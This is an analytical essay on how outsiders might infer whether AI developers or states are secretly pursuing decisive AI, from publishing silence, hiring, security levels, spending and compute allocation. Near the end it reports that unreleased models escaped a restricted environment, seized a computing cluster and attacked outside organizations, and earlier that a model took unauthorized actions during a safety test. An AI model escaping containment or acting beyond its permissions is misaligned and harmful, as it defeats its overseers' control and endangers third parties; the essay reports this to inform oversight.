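In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split, or undergo fission, without any outside trigger. Soviet nuclear research stopped a year later, when Germany invaded and most physicists moved to war work. Flyorov wanted to restart it but could not convince his colleagues or the government. He then noticed that fission research had disappeared from American journals, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

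The inference was good because physicists had strong reasons to publish, so if they had all stopped by 1942, something must have outweighed those reasons. A discovery could build a scientist's reputation only if others could read about it, and nobody yet had a fission product to protect from competitors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recounts in Situational Awareness (2024) that the physicist Leo Szilard urged American colleagues in 1939 and 1940 to keep fission results secret, and most refused at first.

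According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), Flyorov found no fission papers from Britain, the United States or Germany for two years. Soviet physicists had dropped nuclear research for other war work, but that innocent explanation fits the American silence poorly, because the United States was at peace for most of that time.

The silence in the journals could not show how large or advanced a project was. Flyorov told Stalin that the Germans must be working on a bomb as well. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a CIA account of early atomic intelligence, reports that German scientists were indeed working on fission, but with poor coordination and little official backing, and that they ended the war just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Someone relying on the journals alone could not have distinguished that effort from the Manhattan Project.

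Popular accounts also exaggerate what the letter achieved. Linda Hall Library says Stalin promptly set up a bomb program in response, but National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether he ever saw the letter. Stalin had better evidence than the letter. A spy in London had verified in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), and Soviet intelligence had a copy of the British report that judged one feasible. Even then, the head of the secret police worried that the British had planted the information, and the Soviet effort became a crash program only after Hiroshima.

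### When AI companies stop publishing

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that AI researchers had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier, but that the leading companies had since stopped publishing their advances. This resembles how nuclear physicists had stopped publishing research on fission by 1942, but businesses unrelated to weapons also keep their research secret. Aschenbrenner compares AI companies with quantitative trading firms, whose employees told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor.

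RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some AI methods. Disclosing them could end a company's lead and, in some cases, make dangerous capabilities easier for others to build. A company may therefore keep quiet to protect its profits, out of caution, or for both reasons.

Suppose the physics journals would have gone silent with probability 0.9 if there was a secret project and 0.1 if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 9, which would raise a 10% prior to 50%. An AI company today might be silent about its methods with probability 0.95 if it was secretly pursuing a decisive system and 0.85 if it was only protecting its products. That ratio, about 1.1, would raise the same prior to 11%.

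Silence is more informative where trade secrecy can't explain it. DeepSeek has released its models and described its methods in detail, so a sudden stop would be unusual, although the company might just want to charge more. Armies have no commercial reason for secrecy, and the Chinese military still advertises publicly for AI products. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analyzed several hundred of its tenders from six months of 2025, according to Taipei Times (2025). If the AI tenders vanished while tenders for trucks continued, the army would be hiding something, but perhaps only from researchers like Cheung. Soviet officials reacted to exposure by tightening secrecy in 1947. After four German atomic scientists who had visited the Soviet Union for job interviews defected to the West, they began censoring every letter that other Germans in the program sent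 home.

Large secret projects also leak. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how American counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which information about the Manhattan Project reached unauthorized people. But apparent leaks can mislead. In 1943 several clergymen in the American South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. A German spy who heard one of these sermons could have reached the right conclusion from evidence unrelated to the project.

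### Following the specialists

After the war, American and British intelligence tried to follow the Soviet atomic program through the German scientists it recruited. The Soviet Union was hiring many hundreds of Germans for all kinds of programs, so one engineer's recruitment was weak evidence of atomic work. Analysts learned more from the names of recruits with relevant expertise, such as Nikolaus Riehl, who had worked on making uranium metal, and Gustav Hertz, who had discovered a way of separating isotopes. By the end of 1945, they knew that well over a hundred technicians were gathering around a few such leaders for atomic work.

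Lowenhaupt explains that this still did not tell analysts what each group would do, or where. Intercepted letters gave them some locations, including Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where Riehl was living. Then they learned that a plant in East Germany had orders to make 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal. The purity requirements showed that the calcium was for atomic use. When the CIA acquired a bill of lading for three freight cars of the calcium going to Elektrostal, analysts could conclude that the town had a uranium factory and that the Soviet Union was at least trying to build a large reactor for plutonium. But the first Soviet test in 1949 still surprised them, because plutonium production was much further along than they had thought.

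An analyst of AI can also follow well-known specialists to a new employer, but AI has no equivalent of the calcium, because the specialists will use the same chips as everyone else. The analyst therefore has to rely more on which specialists an employer wants to hire and where it puts them.

| Hire | Ordinary reason | What would make it more telling |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers for inference, sales staff | Serving customers | A company with a huge number of chips hires almost none |
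| Researchers who train large models | Keeping products current | They join an employer with nothing to sell |
| Virologists, weapons physicists, hackers | Testing models for dangerous abilities | They work apart from the safety team, with their own compute |
| Staff with security clearances | Government contracts | The people training the main model need clearances too |

Outsiders could easily misread the third row, because a company trying to prevent its models from helping with biological weapons needs some of the same experts, possibly with identical job titles, as one trying to build that capability.

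Job postings are weak evidence of such hires because, like requests for grid power, they require little commitment. A company can advertise jobs it never fills. Recruiters for a secret program would approach people privately, as Soviet officers did in Germany. Postings are probably most useful for detecting ordinary commercial growth. A posting that requires a security clearance suggests government work, which many companies announce anyway.

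The stated aim and hiring of one Chinese institute both suggest that it is pursuing AGI. CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes a state-backed organization, created in late 2020, with AGI as its sole mission and room for 1,000 staff. According to CSET, the institute has recruited about 30 top scientists educated at leading American and British universities. Its director, Zhu Songchun, told state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the Cold War effort that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

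But the institute works on brain-inspired methods that use little data, and has chosen not to build the very large language models that need huge data centers. Its hiring alone would have put it near the top of an analyst's list of possible crash programs, though an analyst who watched only chips might have missed it. The comparison with the bomb is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a director who wants state support has good reason to make it.

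Travel limits are another sign that a government values its specialists. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities reportedly worried that these travelers might reveal secrets, or that American officials might detain them as leverage. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's owner held their passports.

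A government running a crash program might impose these restrictions, but so might one that regards AI as a valuable industry and does not want rivals to hire its best people. The fear of detention is unrelated to what the researchers are building. The restrictions would be stronger evidence of a crash program if they covered one small group and not other AI researchers of similar commercial value, or if the restricted researchers also stopped appearing at conferences inside China.

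### What security levels measure

Besides their methods, developers have to protect their models' weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished model. Someone who steals the file can run the model without paying to train it. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, defined five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers each level should stop. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, they identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. The right-hand column below is a rough guess at who would pay for each level.

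| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who would ordinarily want it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Any business |
| SL2 | Professionals making modest, opportunistic attempts | Most technology companies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Companies with very valuable secrets |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Companies whose models those states want |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same states | Few companies, unless a government requires it or pays |

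An observer can infer almost nothing about intent from stronger security at the lower levels, because any company with valuable secrets should have it. SL5 is more informative because it makes ordinary business harder. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an SL5 facility with limited connectivity, fixed software, and data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Aschenbrenner's list of measures for stopping a determined state includes data centers that are guarded like military bases and have no connection to outside networks, and researchers working in rooms built for classified material.

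Some of these measures might be visible during construction. Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that an eavesdropper can exploit, and a builder can shield a data hall to block them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that existing standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on such signals outside classified settings, so a shielded hall would be unusual for a commercial data center. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Harris and Harris (2025), who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, argues that a national project would need a new data center with security built in from the start. An analyst might therefore look for shielding in new construction.

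But a company can also build a shielded hall as a hedge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* aims to let American AI companies reach SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so. A company following that plan would build the parts with long lead times years ahead, without having decided to use them. Official standards will also make strong security more common. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (August 2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft by the US standards agency NIST. If companies start following such standards, an observer will learn less from finding the same guards and locked racks in 2028 than in 2024.

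### Three readings of stronger security

A company that hardens its security may be protecting trade secrets, keeping a promise about safety, or hiding a project it expects to give it a decisive advantage. A company protecting trade secrets should guard against rivals and disloyal employees while disrupting paying customers as little as possible. A company keeping a safety promise should be willing to accept more disruption, and should want outsiders to know what it has done and ideally to check.

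A company can protect its model weights from theft without hiding what it is building. Conspicuous security hardening shows that the company has something valuable, but a company trying to conceal a decisive project, or how close it is to finishing one, would try to make the hardening inconspicuous too. Refusing outside evaluation, or moving staff to a model that the company won't acknowledge, would be better evidence of concealment.

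A company may have weak security even if it believes it is building something decisive. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that the leading companies said they were building AGI but treated security as an afterthought. He attributed this to competition, because a security measure that slows research by 10% may be good for the country but bad for a company that adopts it alone. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris something similar, guessing that the company feared falling behind more than it feared theft. If this explanation is right, a company in a desperate race might have worse security than one with modest ambitions.

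Harris and Harris also think that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If so, the Chinese government has better evidence of those labs' plans than their job postings and security fences provide.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The main reasons, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to secure the weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work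 such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

A safety commitment explains the announcement better than the other two readings do. Suppose an observer initially thinks all three are equally likely and guesses that a company would make such an announcement with probability 0.3 if it was keeping a safety commitment, 0.1 if it was protecting trade secrets and 0.05 if it was hiding a decisive project. After the announcement, the probabilities of the three readings are 67%, 22% and 11%. The observer's guesses are invented, but the direction seems right, because a company hiding such a project would be giving up time and drawing attention to its next model.

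It is less certain how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it looks short compared with the many years of slowdown that Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it would take to make the risks of AI very small. Investors did not seem to think the delay would lose Anthropic much money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, jumped on the news. Anthropic also had a reason to repair its reputation, since it was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates. If a delay raises the share price and pleases critics, it is a weaker costly signal than six lost weeks would suggest. Reassigning the 100 employees may be a better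 signal, since a company can't easily use them in two places.

The delay also does not show that Anthropic has stopped racing. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in the same essay that pausing AI development is undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first. A company with that view might want especially strong security before training its most capable model. In that case, hardening is better evidence of how powerful the company expects the model to be than of what it plans to do with it.

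Someone watching Anthropic's data centers would probably not have noticed the delay, because the chips could do other work in the meantime. Even an observer who knew that training had stopped could have misread the reason. An earlier Fortune article by Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July. In one of them, a model took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer after problems with its own models. Amodei says that no incident caused the November delay, but outsiders cannot verify this.

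### Could Beijing Military City hide an AGI data center?

A state could use military secrecy to hide an AI project completely. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that China may be doing so. He argues that an enormous military complex southwest of Beijing has the space and security for an AGI campus, and that its military purpose would provide a cover story for both.

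The essay builds on a Financial Times report from the end of January 2025. Satellite images showed a construction site of about 1,500 acres, where the main work had begun in mid-2024, according to Babel's summary of the report, *China is building a military command center in Beijing*. The images also showed deep excavations, according to DefenseMirror's *China Building New Military Command Center*. AsiaNews (2025) adds that guards watch the site closely and that the authorities ban drones and photographs there.

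Even the tunnels are partly inferred. Renny Babiarz, a former government imagery analyst, told the newspaper that the analysis suggested "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways", as quoted in Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025). US officials went further and judged the site to be a wartime command center. A former senior intelligence official expected it to replace an old complex in the nearby Western Hills, according to *Beijing Military City*, a forum thread that reproduces part of the article. Dennis Wilder, who once led the CIA's analysis of China, began his interpretation with "If confirmed".

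Webster added the claim about a data center, and acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site. ChatGPT generated the picture of excavators at work at the top of the essay. The case for a data center is that the complex is huge, guarded and partly underground, and that a nearby lake could supply cooling. But a command bunker for a nuclear war would also be huge, guarded and underground, so those features have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

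The size comparison is also misleading. Webster calls the site far bigger than Meta's planned 92-acre campus in Louisiana, but 92 acres is about 4 million square feet, which is the floor area Meta announced for its buildings, not the area of the land. The 875-acre site at Abilene is a fairer comparison, and the Beijing site is less than twice that size.

Webster correctly adds that a government committed to a covert AGI program would try to hide the evidence, but this argument can make the theory impossible to test. Suppose an observer gives the theory a 2% chance and thinks a careful search would have a 70% chance of finding signs of a hidden campus if one existed. If the search finds nothing, the theory's chance falls to 0.6%. Webster describes his own search as preliminary and non-specialist, so it might have only a 30% chance of finding such signs, and finding nothing would lower the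 theory's chance to 1.4%. If the concealment were perfect, the theory's chance would stay at 2%, and no observation of the site could raise it.

The heat would probably make concealment far from perfect, though Webster suggests that the lake could partly mask it. 500 megawatts of waste heat would warm a lake of one square kilometer, five meters deep, by about 2°C a day before any of it escaped into the air. An ice-free lake would be easy to spot in a Beijing winter. Thermal images that showed the lake freezing normally, or a power supply suited only to offices and bunkers, would be strong evidence against a large working data center, but would not rule out a small one or a hall that doesn't have its chips yet.

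The project would also need researchers who have trained very large models, and China's best-known ones work at companies where colleagues and competitors would notice if they left. If a group of them resigned, stopped publishing and did not turn up at another company, that would be much better evidence for Webster's theory than the size of the building site. Webster's essay does not name anyone who has disappeared this way.

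## Reading developers: what the capacity is for

Leading AI companies usually say openly what they want to build. OpenAI's charter commits it to AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Meta calls its research group Meta Superintelligence Labs. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that several developers also explicitly aim to automate AI research, and that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that this could be complete by 2028. Because these goals are public, the companies' buildup is more useful for judging how much they will spend to reach them and whether some of the capacity has another purpose.

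### Stated aims and spending

Any company can say it is seeking AGI, and saying so can attract researchers and investors, so the claim alone is weak evidence. Spending makes it more credible. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company that only wanted to sound ambitious could have spent far less. Employees also seem to take the goal seriously. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development.

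Industry-wide spending is harder to interpret. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, or around 2% of US GDP. They write that the money going into data centers worldwide has "a single goal: building transformative AI". But the study's financial model can explain the companies' hurry without that goal. In the model, an ordinary investor who owns a 100-megawatt US data center would lose $543 million from a one-year delay, more than the $441 million they would lose if the price of electricity doubled. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a developer who gets chips sooner can train better models, but the benefits they list are more customers, more revenue and better tools for building the next model.

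The investor David Cahn made a more careful argument in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025). People were then discussing data centers needing 100 or even 250 gigawatts, and he concluded that only AGI could justify them. In his view, Microsoft and Amazon seemed to be pursuing ordinary adoption of AI, but only AGI could explain the spending of Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave. In the costly-signal terms used earlier, he was arguing that the cost exceeded any plausible commercial return, so the builders must want something else.

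That inference depends on the forecast of the commercial return, and revenue has grown far beyond the figures Cahn had. When Cahn wrote, Anthropic was taking in a little over $5 billion a year. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year. The argument also fits Oracle and CoreWeave poorly, because they rent computers to other companies and mainly need paying customers. Cahn may still be right about 250 gigawatts, which would cost roughly $8 trillion to $10 trillion at Epoch AI's prices, but nobody has built that much, and proposing it takes little commitment.

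### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A US company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue if the S-1 misleads them, so it is better evidence than an interview. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, but this is broad enough to fit almost any buildup.

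In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds a more specific aim further into the filing. He reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also thinks Anthropic wrote the filing to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and that the filing downplays the dangers. If so, such an unusual ambition probably deserves to be taken seriously, although some investors may find it attractive.

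Press reports of Anthropic's spending commitments vary widely, partly because writers counted different things, and someone comparing only headlines might think that Anthropic had nearly doubled its plans within weeks. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports at least $518 billion, from a confidential draft that Reuters had seen. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, calculated $542 billion to $567 billion from the public filing of October 26, while Mowshowitz calculated roughly $800 billion from the same filing. Forlini's total leaves out $125.2 billion in rent for data centers that partners will run for Anthropic, which she lists separately. An amendment in early November put the commitments at $895.4 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports $900.9 billion from another amendment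 on November 10.

Some of the commitments are also firmer than others. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the early November total depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. That leaves about $682 billion that Anthropic cannot easily get out of.

The payment dates are more informative than the total. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic would take in $68 billion over those months if revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, and about $87 billion if revenue grew by 10% a quarter. Revenue had just grown by 47% in one quarter, so a company interested only in sales could have agreed to the first year's payments without much worry.

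Anthropic owes about another $381 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year, which it can pay only by becoming a much larger business or continuing to raise money. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time. Signing contracts like these is a costly signal that Anthropic expects demand to keep growing. It is much weaker evidence of whether the company expects that demand to come from AGI or from very good office software.

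### Commercial reasons to build so much

Cloud companies can build for AI without having any opinion about AGI, because developers rent the capacity. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its contracts in the draft filing at $111 billion with Google's cloud business, $110 billion with Amazon's and $31 billion with Microsoft. With contracts like these, a cloud company only has to believe that Anthropic will pay. Adding the technology companies' $670 billion to Anthropic's $900.9 billion would therefore count some of the same computers twice, once when the owner buys them and again when Anthropic rents them.

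Fear of falling behind can make a company build more than it expects to need. Let U be what it loses for each unit of capacity it turns out to lack, and O what it loses for each unit it turns out not to need. A standard result in operations research, called the newsvendor rule, is that the company should build until the probability of having enough capacity is

U ÷ (U + O)

Suppose that being a gigawatt short would lose a developer $6 billion in sales, while a spare gigawatt would cost it $2 billion. It should then build enough to have a 75% chance of meeting demand. If it can rent out the spare gigawatt and lose only $0.5 billion, it should build enough to raise that chance to 92%. A good rental market for spare capacity therefore gives purely commercial companies a reason to overbuild, so idle chips are poor evidence of a secret plan.

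Such a market now exists. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX, the owner of Colossus. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. Parekh reports that SpaceX then made its first profit as a public company, driven by its AI business. The deals are some evidence that SpaceX is not, at least now, trying to reach a breakthrough before anyone else, though an analyst watching the turbines arrive at Colossus in 2025 might reasonably have inferred that Elon Musk wanted to. A company that was sure the next two years would be decisive would be reluctant to rent its chips to a competitor during them.

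Cheap finance is a less flattering explanation. A builder that borrows most of the money may go ahead with a bad project because the lenders will bear much of the loss. For example, an owner might put up $2 billion for a $10 billion data center and borrow the other $8 billion through a separate company. If there is a 30% chance that the data center will be worth $20 billion and a 70% chance that it will be worth $4 billion, it is worth $8.8 billion on average, less than it cost. But the owner keeps $12 billion after repaying the debt if things go well and can walk away if they don't. Ignoring interest, it gets back $3.6 billion on average for its $2 billion, so it could want the project without having any strategic aim.

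Lenders who understood those odds would refuse to lend, so the explanation requires that some lenders don't understand them. Large cloud companies have been borrowing heavily through bonds, and in November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system.

Some AI financing is also circular, meaning that suppliers fund their own customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also rent computers to it, compete with it and use its models. Forlini also lists potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure: $20 billion from Google, $15 billion from Amazon and $42 billion from Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips. The money can return to the suppliers as revenue, which supports their share prices and makes it easier for them to invest again.

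Agreement between companies is good evidence when they decide independently, but these companies do not. If three of four large companies are spending heavily on AI partly because the fourth has promised to rent what they build, with money they helped provide, then the spending reflects fewer than four separate judgments that something enormous is coming.

All these explanations assume that an observer can distinguish a commercial aim from a strategic one. In a developer's case, this may be impossible even in principle. If Anthropic is right that it will lose its business to whichever rival first gets AI to improve AI, then a chief executive who cares only about profit has to pursue that capability, just as one with strategic aims would.

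### How developers divide their compute

Developers use compute mainly to run experiments to find out what works, carry out the final training runs that produce released models, and serve users. The final runs can be a small part of a frontier developer's total compute, though people often imagine them when they picture its data center.

The best-known breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) that year, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, basic research and other work, including generating artificial training data.

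| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | More than half | Less than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third |

The Anthropic figures are the newest and come from the company itself (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). OpenAI's 2025 accounts roughly support Epoch AI's even split, though the two relevant figures both include costs other than compute. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending went to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, while the cost of revenue, which includes running models for users, was $7.5 billion.

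The breakdown is hardest to find for the companies with the most chips. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips. Meta's figure is uncertain for the same reason.

Total spending is also a bad guide to the size of any single training run. OpenAI had a larger budget by the time it trained GPT-5, but Epoch AI argues that the model's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Developing GPT-5 probably still took more compute overall once experiments are included.

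The 2024 estimate has a further gap that matters for inferring intentions. Epoch AI started from reports of OpenAI's total compute spending and estimated the cost of final training runs only for models that OpenAI released or published. If OpenAI had trained a large model and kept it private, the estimate would have included its cost in the $4.5 billion for everything else. There is no sign that this happened, but the method couldn't have detected it.

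A company that uses a large share of its compute for research may be trying to keep its present customers, not just prioritizing future systems. Customers who can leave at any time will often go to whoever has the best model, so a company that stopped doing research could soon have no customers. The research share can also fall while the amount of research grows. OpenAI's share fell between 2024 and 2025, but its total compute more than quadrupled, so it was doing much more research.

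Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 is a better test because the company had to choose between research and profit. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, which Rijo attributes to $5 billion of short-term compute. If Anthropic was still using most of its compute for R&D, it could have moved some of those chips to customers and rented less. It apparently preferred to report a loss just before going public, when a profit would have been especially welcome. This is decent evidence that Anthropic puts a very high value on its research, but it doesn't show why, since the research may just have been work on the next product.

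### Telling training from inference

If companies won't say how they divide their compute, outsiders can try to work it out from the data centers. Location helps very little, because a signal can cross the United States and return in under a tenth of a second, while a model may need many seconds or even minutes to finish an answer. A chatbot's computers can therefore be almost anywhere. The purpose of a site can also change. Forlini describes software that Anthropic spent years developing to assign work to chips across several cloud companies and four chipmakers.

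Network traffic and power draw would be better guides, but the traffic stays inside the building and batteries can hide the swings in power. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study how states could check each other's use of AI chips. Their proposals include a set of sensors to measure things like power use, and a device to intercept data passing between chips. Both need to be inside the data center and require solving open technical problems. They regard satellite images as only a supplement.

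Verification tools are immature, even when the owner cooperates. IFP says that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification for AI, by an optimistic count. It recommends prize competitions for working out what a data center is doing from measurements such as power draw, which suggests that nobody can yet do this reliably when the operator is trying to fool them.

Recent training methods make the task harder because they contain a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a developer improves a model through trial and error:

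1. The model attempts a large number of tasks, such as writing programs or proving theorems.
2. A checker scores each attempt, for instance by running the program.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.
4. The improved model tries again.

The first step is inference. The model produces text as it would for a paying customer, and a long task may take hours. Only the third step looks like traditional training, and it can be a small part of the run. The chips doing the first step need to communicate with one another much less than chips in pretraining do, so a developer can spread them over several sites.

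Internal agents, which are AI systems that write code and run experiments for the developer itself, blur the distinction further. Their computing is physically inference, but its purpose is to build the next model.

Suppose a developer uses 50% of its compute for customers, 10% for pretraining, 25% for reinforcement learning and 15% for internal agents, and that four-fifths of the reinforcement learning compute goes to attempts at tasks. An inspector with perfect instruments would classify 85% of the compute as inference, and might conclude that the company was mostly serving customers when half of its compute was going into new systems. These percentages are invented, but the problem gets worse as developers move work from pretraining to reinforcement learning and agents.

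It may therefore be better to ask who receives the output. Answers to customers bring in revenue, whereas the developer keeps the output of internal agents and reinforcement learning. Comparing a company's revenue with its compute gives a crude estimate of how much compute it uses internally. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. If that ratio fell sharply while prices and efficiency stayed the same, the company would probably either be using more compute internally or have overestimated demand.

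### Wanting to lead and wanting something dangerous

A developer may want the most capable model without wanting a weapon, but both aims need the same cluster, and often the same training run. IFP describes Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos as a significant jump in the cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to make its models better at programming, and a model that is very good at finding flaws in software can help someone fix them or exploit them. An outsider who correctly judged that the company wanted to sell programming tools could still have failed to foresee what those tools would be able to do.

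The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. A group inside a large developer that wanted to adapt an existing model for attacks might need 1,000 H100-equivalents for a few weeks. That would be 0.06% of the about 1.74 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, far too little to show up in purchases, construction or power use. Although the size of a buildup is good evidence that a developer intends to lead, it is almost no evidence of an intention to cause harm.

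Danger can also arise when nobody intends it. In July 2026, according to IFP, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the restricted environment they were running in, took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters, and attacked outside organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Even perfect knowledge of OpenAI's intentions would not have helped anyone foresee this. For a government worried about accidents, a developer's competence and the strength of its internal controls may matter more than its goals.

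A third possibility, between ordinary leadership and deliberate harm, is that a developer keeps its best systems for itself. IFP worries that automated research could widen the gap between a company's internal models and the ones it sells, giving the company great economic power or a large advantage in areas like cyber operations. The company's hardware would look like any other frontier developer's. The only outward sign might be that sales grow more slowly than compute, but a disappointing product would cause that too.

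### Information that would help

Outsiders could learn much more from a few numbers that developers already have than from better photographs of their buildings. IFP lists many kinds of information it would like companies to publish. The right-hand column below shows what each might help an observer distinguish.

| Information | What it would help to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Compute used for pretraining, reinforcement learning, other research and commercial inference | Serving customers and developing new systems |
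| Compute used for experiments that AI systems design, and how often people review the work | Ordinary research and an attempt to automate it |
| The difference in ability between internal and public models | Building products and accumulating a private advantage |
| Incidents and safety test results, including for internal models | A danger the developer knows about and one it has not looked for |

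Some of these numbers would still need interpretation. A developer might hold back its best model because it is dangerous, too expensive to run for customers, or something the company wants to keep for its own use. A longer delay would suggest a stronger reason, since a company that sells AI gives up revenue for every month it waits. How the company uses the model in the meantime would also help explain the delay. Six months of safety tests would suggest caution, while six months of running most of the company's research would suggest that the company values the model more as a researcher than as a product.

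Safety test results have a different weakness because the developer usually chooses the tests and decides what to publish. A good result for a public model is also weak evidence about an internal one with fewer safeguards.

American law requires little of this. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act make frontier developers publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but IFP says neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would make developers report such incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. That would help US officials but not the public or other governments.

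For most of the rest, including the division of compute, IFP prefers voluntary publication to a legal mandate. Developers with reassuring numbers have the most reason to publish, so the first disclosures will probably make the industry look better than it is. But if four of the five largest developers published how much compute they reserve for automated research, the fifth would find it harder to justify withholding its figure as an ordinary trade secret.

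Employees are another source of information, and learning from them requires no new hardware. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews relatively ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A researcher who works on a training run usually knows what the model is for, and still knows it after moving to a competitor.

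## Reading states: the dispute over whether China is racing to AGI

Many people in the American AI industry argue that the United States cannot slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports often hearing this from people who first say they are not China experts. The argument assumes that the Chinese government is racing to AGI, so it matters whether anyone can tell if it is.

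"China" here covers a Communist Party leadership that sets priorities, provinces that spend money on them, and private companies that train the models. "Racing" could mean a sprint, in which leaders expect AGI within a few years and run a crash program to get it first, or a long-term pursuit, in which AGI is one distant goal among several. Most people who doubt that there is a race think the leadership wants diffusion, the spread of useful AI through factories, hospitals and offices.

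### Official language

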